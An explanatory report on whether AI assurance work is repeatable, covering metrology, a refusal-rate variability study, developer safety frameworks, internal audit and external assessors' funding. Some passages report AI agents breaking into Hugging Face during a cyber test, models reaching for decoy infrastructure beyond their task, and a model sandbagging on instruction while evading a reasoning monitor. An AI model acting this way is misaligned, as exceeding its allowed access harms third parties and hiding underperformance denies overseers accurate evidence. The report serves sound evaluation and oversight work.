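# Repeatable assurance for AI systems: in-house teams and external auditors

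## What assurance is, and what makes it repeatable

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the company behind it, so that other people can rely on a stated conclusion. The conclusion might be that a chatbot refuses to help with dangerous requests, or that a developer protects its models well enough against theft. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public have reasons to want such conclusions, but few of them have the access and expertise to check for themselves. How much they can rely on someone else's check depends a good deal on whether a second competent team doing the same work would reach the same conclusion.

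Assurance is meant to bring people's trust in an AI system into line with what the system deserves. Otherwise, people may trust a bad system and run risks they don't know about, or distrust a good one and lose its benefits. The word comes from accounting. In British policy, the term "AI assurance" goes back to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that began a programme on it in 2020 and later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). The CDEI described the programme in a blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), and that December published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The roadmap divides the task into an information problem, which is to evaluate reliably and consistently whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is to get that evidence, in a usable form, to the people who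 will act on it.

### Assurance, audit and evaluation

A financial audit is the familiar comparison. A company's directors prepare its accounts. An outside accountant examines them against accounting rules and gives an opinion. Shareholders and lenders, who never see the ledgers, rely on that opinion. CDEI took from the accounting profession a list of five elements that any such engagement needs:

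- three parties: one responsible for the thing under examination, one who examines it, and one who relies on the result
- a subject matter that the examiner can evaluate consistently
- criteria, meaning the written requirements against which the examiner judges the evidence
- enough evidence, of good enough quality
- a conclusion

In AI, the responsible party is usually the developer, and the subject matter may be a model, its safeguards or the way the company makes decisions. Criteria are harder to carry over from accounting. Accountants have detailed reporting rules, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards for AI were still developing, which left it unclear what requirements either the systems or their assessors should meet.

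An audit is an assurance engagement that judges evidence against criteria fixed beforehand. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations supply some of the evidence that an audit judges, and assurance is the wider activity that includes both. A benchmark score on its own is not an audit, because nobody has set a passing score or checked that the tested model is the one customers get.

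Definitions of these terms vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model or an organisation. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audit from assurance. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and looks for failures. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They still treat audit as one part of assurance.

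In 2021, RTAU pointed out a more troublesome confusion, that people were already using "audit" for two different activities. One is the compliance audit, which examines an organisation's records and conduct. The other is the bias audit, in which a tester feeds inputs to a system and observes the outputs, for instance by submitting two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. Such a test is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit if someone has decided beforehand how large a difference is too large.

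Assurance also varies by who carries it out. In first-party assurance, an organisation examines its own product. In second-party assurance, a customer or business partner with a stake in the product examines it before relying on it. In third-party assurance, an independent outsider examines it. In finance, a company's internal audit department is a first party, a bank that goes through a borrower's books before lending is a second party, and an outside audit firm is a third party.

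Sources differ on who counts as a "third party". Kim and colleagues include anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for genuine independence and careful management of conflicts of interest.

External auditors are more readily believed than in-house teams, though they usually see less. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that the public doubts internal audits because companies carry them out in different ways and seldom share the results. Both reasons bear on whether an audit can be repeated as much as on whether it is honest, because nobody outside the company can redo a check without knowing its method or its result. An external audit has much the same problem if the firm keeps its method private.

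### Repeatable and reproducible

Repeating a measurement reliably is a central concern of metrology, the study of measurement. The field has begun to reach AI assurance directly. *One year on*, from the British technology trade association techUK, mentions a role for the National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement in grounding assurance in metrology.

ISO's international standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) starts from the observation that tests on seemingly identical items in seemingly identical circumstances do not generally give identical results. Some scatter is unavoidable, and how much appears depends on the conditions, so ISO defines two extremes. Scatter is smallest under repeatability conditions, where the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment, within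 a short time. It is largest under reproducibility conditions, where the method and the items stay the same but the operators, the equipment and the facility all change.

In assurance, a process is repeatable if the same team, following the same procedure on the same system, gets the same result within a stated margin. It is reproducible if a different competent team, with the same procedure and access, also gets that result within the margin. The definition needs a margin because "the same result" could otherwise mean anything from exact numerical agreement to a shared impression that the system is broadly fine. Statisticians express the margin using standard deviations.

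Much real work falls between the extremes. The 2012 international vocabulary of metrology, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes, calls this "intermediate precision", where the same procedure is repeated in the same place over a longer period, perhaps with new operators or recalibrated instruments. An AI company that reruns a safety test three months later with a new engineer in charge is in roughly that position. The vocabulary also recommends that a specification list which conditions changed and which did not, and AI assessors could start doing this now.

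Computer scientists sometimes use the words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under its current rules, a result is "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and "replicated" when the group builds everything from scratch. Before 2020 the ACM used the two words the other way round. It swapped them to match usage in other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), and badges from before the change keep their old meaning. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found that authors often treat the two words as synonyms. Anyone relying on a claim that an AI test "replicates" therefore needs to check who repeated the test and which parts they rebuilt.

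The ISO standard behind these definitions covers only methods that yield a number on a continuous scale, such as a refusal rate. The standard doesn't cover an auditor's finding that a company's safeguards are adequate, or the paragraph that the public eventually reads.

### Four things that can repeat

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and an assessor checks this. Each of four parts of the check may or may not be repeatable.

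The *test result* is the number the test produces, in this example the share of dangerous requests the chatbot refused. It repeats if a rerun gives the same number within the margin.

The *procedure* is the written method, which specifies the requests to send, the settings to use, and how to grade the answers. It is repeatable if a second team, working from the document alone, does the same things. Under OIML's vocabulary, the document should be detailed enough for an operator to perform the measurement.

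The *judgement* is the step from evidence to finding. It is repeatable if two assessors with the same evidence reach the same finding, a property that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls inter-rater reliability.

The *published conclusion* is what outsiders read. It is repeatable if the same findings would lead to the same public statement, with the same scope and degree of confidence, whoever wrote it.

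Larsen (2025) ran a similar check in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections and sent each one 20 times to four small open models, varying the random seed and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. A separate AI model then labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen lists the software versions, the seeds and the grader's instructions, so another team could follow the procedure closely.

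The results for individual requests varied much more. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests did not receive the same label in all 20 runs. A tester who sent each request once could have recorded a refusal where the next tester recorded compliance.

Grading also varied, even when the answers were the same. Larsen had two AI graders, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same answers from two of the models under the same three-way scheme. They agreed 89.1 per cent of the time, but most answers were plain refusals, and given how often each grader used each label, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 71 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was 83.1 per cent according to the Llama grader and 79.3 per cent according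 to the Claude grader. If the developer had promised at least 80 per cent, the model would have passed only with the Llama grader.

Choosing what to publish can widen the gap further. The Llama grader labelled another 10.9 per cent of that model's answers as partial, meaning that they gave some help with warnings attached. A developer who counts those as refusals could announce a refusal rate of 94 per cent, while an auditor who does not would report 83 per cent, and both would be accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information about AI systems rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. A reader who saw only one of these figures would therefore have little chance of working out the other.

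Instability in one part of an assessment does not always change the verdict. If the developer had promised only to refuse more than half of dangerous requests, every assessor would have reached the same verdict despite the disagreement between the graders, though from somewhat different numbers. A test needs to be more consistent when its result is close to the promised threshold.

Larsen's figures come from direct, undisguised requests to models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may vary less. The parts can diverge in the same ways outside this experiment, though the amount of variation is specific to it.

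### What repetition is good for, and what it leaves open

Assurance needs to be repeatable partly so that companies can be compared. ISO warns against concluding that two batches of a product differ in quality when ordinary variation in measurement could explain the difference, and Larsen's data show how easily this mistake could be made with AI. According to the Llama grader's labels, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused about 91 per cent of requests (calculated from Larsen's published counts), eight points more than Llama 3.1 8B. When the Claude grader labelled the same answers, the gap was two points. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on the grader, which makes it weak evidence for a buyer choosing between the models. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that one-off assessments may well find the same problems as a standard process but do not let anyone compare systems.

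The same holds for tracking one system over time. Developers keep changing their models and the products around them, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit conclusions expire after a set period. A new check can only show that the system has changed if the method has stayed the same, or if someone has measured how much a change of method affects the result.

Repetition also lets a regulator who doubts an auditor check the work by asking another team to redo part of it. If the process is reproducible, a large discrepancy suggests a mistake or misconduct. Otherwise, the discrepancy proves very little, and a careless auditor can blame the test.

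Repeatable results can still be wrong. Under ISO's definition, precision depends only on random error and "does not relate to the true value". Metrologists use a separate word, trueness, for how close the average of many results comes to the correct value. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high will be off by the same amount every day, whoever uses it. OIML's vocabulary calls this systematic error, the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Averaging more measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

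A repeatable test can still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. A chatbot could refuse every blunt request in a test set, on every run and with every grader, but comply when someone rephrased the request as fiction. It could also earn a perfect score by refusing everything, including requests for cough medicine. In a milder case, Larsen found that the models complied least often, 3.0 per cent of the time, at the highest temperature setting. Larsen suspects that this reflects less coherent answers rather than safer behaviour, since a garbled reply doesn't help anyone cause harm and the grader does not count it as compliance.

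Laboratories catch systematic error by measuring something whose value they already know, such as a weight with a certified mass. ISO accepts reference values from scientific theory, certification by a recognised organisation, or consensus from collaborative experiments. Where none of these is available, it accepts the average of the measurements themselves. AI testers mostly have to rely on this average, because no theory predicts how often a chatbot should refuse and no organisation certifies a correct refusal rate. But an average of many tests cannot reveal an error that all the tests share. To find one, testers have to look outside the procedure, for example at what people get the chatbot to produce once it is in use.

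## How developers check their own systems

The company that builds a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is the first to check it. Engineers test the model during training, specialists in areas such as biology and hacking test it again before release, and managers decide whether the results are good enough. Whether a second team could repeat the work depends on how the company divides these jobs and how much its staff write down.

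### The three lines

Risk managers often describe this division of work with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in its current form in 2020. The first two lines are part of management. The first makes the product and manages its day-to-day risks, and the second consists of risk specialists who advise the first, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which is separate from management. It checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

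In an AI company, the first line includes the researchers who train a model, the engineers who test it, and the executive who decides to release it. The second line includes a safety committee that reviews the test results. An internal auditor would check that the testers followed the written procedure, the committee saw all the results, and the executive followed the company's rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their procedures for an outsider to identify the main roles. The table below draws on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026.

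| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First line: builds and tests | Research and evaluation staff | Research staff and internal subject experts |
| First line: decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Second line: reviews and challenges | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, in part, the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Third line: audits the process | No internal audit role in the framework | A regular "internal review", with no named reviewer |
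| Board and similar bodies | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit neatly into either the first or the second line of defence. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, which is first-line work, but also oversees whether the company is carrying out its policy and receives staff reports of violations, which is closer to the second line. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell from an earlier version of the policy which line the post belonged to. Staff can report a violation to another executive instead of the officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct.

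OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, since its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and its leaders decide. But Stelling and colleagues point out that the leaders can also decide without the group.

### From threshold to release

Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies that made a promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul have published one. These frameworks are also acquiring legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with these rules.

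A developer's framework has most of the elements of an assurance engagement. Its thresholds are the criteria, the tests supply the evidence, and the decision to release is the conclusion. The framework lacks a separate examiner, because the company responsible for the model also examines it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example of how the process works.

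OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

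OpenAI first runs automated tests of a model's capabilities. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score at which the model may have reached a given capability level. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Over the next few weeks, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data had included those flaws, so staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra again did far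 better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In sessions led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Another team at OpenAI could easily rerun the automated tests. Getting from the scores to a "Critical" rating would be harder to repeat, because the definition doesn't give a number for "many" systems and OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement. A second team with the same evidence might have stopped at "cannot rule out". In this case OpenAI chose the stricter label, at some disadvantage to itself, so there is little reason to suspect that commercial pressure determined the result.

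**Safeguards.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened security. It also tested the new safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, while Sol refused 59 per cent. Another test used decoys to check whether the model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

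Under the framework, staff put such evidence and an assessment of the remaining risk into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

**Report and sign-off.** The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The public learned of the company's conclusion from *Path to Astra*, which does not mention the group. Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long public document with the test results and known weaknesses. OpenAI also keeps an internal record of what the group decided and why, and employees can ask for a summary.

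Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models, and it adds an extra analysis when it releases a much more capable one. Internal experts write the report, other staff look for weaknesses in its methods, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At least 200 employees, and in some cases outside reviewers, see the full text. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after approval. They have to approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

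A Risk Report is an argument, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The problem also exists within a single company. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

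### Internal audit, the missing line

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which proposed an internal audit for companies to carry out before releasing an AI product. The auditors would agree on the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and consider whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Each stage would produce documents so that a later reader could trace how the team reached its decision.

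Raji and colleagues focused on individual products. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent unit with a mandate from the board and sets out four choices a company would have to make.

An audit's scope can include the model (for example, whether the danger tests reflect its real behaviour), the systems around it (such as security, logging and incident response), or governance (whether the right people make decisions with the right information). Findings about models cost the most and go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks and models keep appearing. Governance findings are cheaper and last longer, but they can look reassuring even when the technology is failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but its staff had not patched a known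 flaw that attackers later used.

OpenAI has since disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In an audit of systems, an auditor could look for this kind of gap by comparing a list of all such runs with a list of monitored runs. Two auditors who did so would probably agree, but they would be less likely to agree on whether a risk is acceptable.

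A company also has to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can see confidential material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself fairly. Auditors who come from the safety teams may end up checking controls they helped to design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing. An outside firm can be brought in quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how people work and has to handle sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in specialists as needed. This could also make audits more repeatable, since one person would stay responsible for the method as the specialists changed.

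In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, which may be often enough for an AI company's governance but is slow for its models. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and continuous automated checks on things like access controls. Someone also has to check that the automated checks work.

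The last choice is what information the auditor gets to see. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can confirm that a control exists on paper. To find out whether it works, the auditor needs interviews, incident records, logs and test results, and sometimes access to the model. If the company withholds these, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. All these recommendations come from professional standards and other industries rather than from a trial at an AI company.

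AI companies show little sign of having made a start. Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 50 per cent if it covers the practice moderately well, and 100 per cent if it could hardly cover it better. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four groups equal weight.

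Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54. The results for internal audit were among the weakest:

| Company | Internal audit score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% |
| G42, Anthropic | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

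Microsoft places its framework under its general corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check compliance with procedures, so even Microsoft's score is open to doubt.

The scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Meta and Amazon probably have internal audit departments, as is standard at listed companies, but a zero means that their AI safety frameworks give those departments no role. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, although the current version still doesn't name an internal audit unit. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

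The scoring is also an assessment that someone might want to repeat. One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. But a consensus score doesn't show how much two people working separately would have disagreed.

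### The conflict of interest

A developer that assesses its own model stands to lose money if it finds that the model isn't ready yet. Even honest testers may feel pressure to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of what can go wrong when developers check their own systems. The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee later concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and described cases in which the authorised employees had failed to alert the regulator to safety problems. Gomez and colleagues draw a further lesson from later audits, which found that Boeing employees were systematically failing to follow documented procedures.

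Unlike Boeing, which worked to the regulator's standards and needed the regulator's certificate, a developer under a frontier safety framework writes the standard and decides whether its own model meets it. If the model falls short, the developer can therefore change the standard without anyone misreporting a test.

### Why the work often fails to repeat

A lack of time can lead even honest teams to produce work that nobody could repeat. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed several lapses. One round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline because staff wanted to draw out the model's abilities more fully. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A team with more time might have obtained higher scores from the same model. Anthropic thought the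 risk was low and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

Developers also change their methods from one model to the next. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have all changed. For Astra, it retired two of its three older tests of biological design and introduced three new ones. It also dropped some tests of resistance to malicious instructions on which recent models had scored near the maximum. These changes may be sensible, since a test that every model passes is no longer informative, but they make it harder to compare Astra with earlier models.

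The criteria also change. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy, one of which revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions promised to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. The February rewrite removed the unilateral form of that promise. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether Anthropic had kept to its policy, because they used versions from different months. Anthropic publishes a change log, so they could at least find the reason. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. By then, OpenAI already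 suspected that Astra had reached that level.

A second team also needs to know what the first one decided and why. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, since many of them work on several projects at once. Public documents can also become vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils with a role in reviewing risks, but Stelling and colleagues found only an "appropriate governance function" in the next version. The company may keep good internal records, but an outsider trying to reconstruct a decision would no longer know which group to ask about.

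Poor records matter more when staff change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. On either account, several people now share the responsibility. Rapid hiring also makes records more important, because new employees can repeat only what their predecessors wrote down or can still explain. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. These changes are a reason to expect inconsistency, but they do not show how much there is.

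Finally, someone must have the authority to order a test redone. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more testing before a release, but its recommendations do not bind the company's leaders. Employees at both companies can report suspected policy violations, which may lead to an investigation, but they cannot require a new test. An internal audit unit with a mandate from the board could redo the work without permission from the managers who originally approved it.

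### What insiders do better

Developers can test versions of a model that refuse almost nothing, read its full reasoning and look up the exact settings of past tests, which no outsider can easily do. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. Embedded assessors, who come from outside organisations and work temporarily in a developer's offices, can narrow this gap in access but not close it.

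Insiders can also repeat tests constantly. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that earlier fixes still hold. During training and testing, its automated monitors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. An outside assessor who visits for a few weeks before a release cannot provide this kind of continuous checking.

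But daily reruns do not remove systematic errors. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not mean that it deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests. Still, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, in which case every rerun could understate what the model can do.

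Insiders are better placed to find ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because staff had set up the original runs wrongly. OpenAI also reported scores on the retired biology tests one last time, alongside scores on their replacements. Because both sets of scores are for the same model, a later team can start to separate the effect of the new tests from the effect of a new model.

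## Who the external auditors are and who pays them

The outsiders who check AI developers' work range from nonprofits with a few dozen staff to Accenture, a consulting company with several hundred thousand. Some sell their services to developers, some sell to businesses that use AI, and some take no payment.

### The kinds of assessor

Nonprofits have published much of the outside work on frontier models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Transluce builds software for examining how AI agents behave and publishes its own evaluations.

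Some governments have their own testing teams, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and both test models by agreement with the developers.

Certification and testing bodies come from product safety. The British Standards Institution (BSI) charges customers to examine their algorithms, models and data and check that an AI system works as intended. UL Solutions, an American company that tests and certifies products, has also taken an interest in frontier models, and one of its employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

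Professional services firms are newer to the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the project. The team will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and will attack the models to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming.

Specialist companies sell narrower services. For example, the security firm Irregular assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, and other firms audit hiring software for bias on behalf of employers.

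Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, of which he is the lead author. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a think tank that wants outside audits of frontier AI to become universal. It plans a few pilot audits to work out how they could be done, but does not intend to provide them regularly.

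The UK government put the number of companies in the country's AI assurance market at more than 524. It estimated their gross value added in 2024, roughly the value of what they produced minus the cost of what they bought in, at £1.01 billion. The same document also mentions 161 firms without explaining the difference, though the wording suggests two definitions. The 524 are companies "operating in the market", which could include foreign firms and AI developers that sell assurance tools alongside other products, while the 161 are "UK-based assurance firms", which sounds like a narrower group. Third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market, so neither figure is a count of independent auditors.

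### Three ways to check a developer's work

An external assessor can run its own tests, repeat the developer's tests, or review the developer's analysis without testing anything.

External auditors commonly run their own tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' abilities, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer and the other three, all about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. Government institutes also run their own tests. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each tested it, together covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

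A new test can reveal something the developer never thought to look for. But if the assessor gets a worse result than the developer, they may have measured different things.

OpenAI also uses a looser version of this approach, described in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gave biology experts a version of GPT-5 that answers every request and asked them to try their own scenarios. The experts then scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. This method draws on experience that no fixed set of questions contains, but it would be hard to reproduce because a second panel would invent different scenarios.

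Repeating a developer's tests is the most direct way to find out whether they are reproducible, but clear examples are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This showed that a developer's tests can work on a competitor's model, but not whether a different team would get the same results, because each company ran its own tests. To find that out, Anthropic would have had to run OpenAI's tests on OpenAI's models and compare the scores with OpenAI's.

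Cost is one reason outsiders don't run such tests themselves more often. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached the company's High threshold. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment or expertise for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead.

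The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared records of the test runs and details of the retraining, and the assessors recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of the recommendations. It published a list of those it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest, so outsiders can see how the assessors affected the work. However, nobody outside OpenAI reproduced the results.

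METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in a similar way, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking actions on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic assessed the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

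A reviewer can spot a weak argument or a missing experiment, but has to take most of the underlying data on trust. For example, a reviewer would probably have accepted the HealthBench scores that OpenAI later had to correct, but an assessor who reran the test might have noticed the mistake.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in the form of money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the result. Assessors have adopted quite different arrangements of their own, which they describe in policies such as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

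| Assessor | What it receives from AI developers or their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | No money from developers and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but a significant amount of free model use |
| Transluce | No money from developers in 2025, but donations from Anthropic employees (32% of revenue) and OpenAI employees (6%) |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for fees at market rates |
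| Accenture | Direct funding from Anthropic for the embedded work |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Public bodies, funded by taxpayers |

Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026, but 38 per cent of its income in 2025 came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that would give a donor control over what it publishes. Its percentages cover only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would not include a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still owned shares in it.

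Ethics rules for financial auditors generally become stricter once a single client provides more than about 10 to 15 per cent of a firm's fees, because the firm might then be afraid to lose that client.

A small AI assessor would struggle to stay under such a limit. Few prices are public, partly because contracts like OpenAI's make their own terms confidential, but suppose a basic engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. To keep a client that pays $1 million a year below 15 per cent of its income, an assessor would need to earn about $6.7 million in total, or $10 million under a 10 per cent limit. If all its income came from frontier developers paying equal fees, it would need at least seven of them to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks when Stelling and colleagues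 scored them. An assessor could meet the limit more easily by selling other services too, but it might then worry about losing that business as well.

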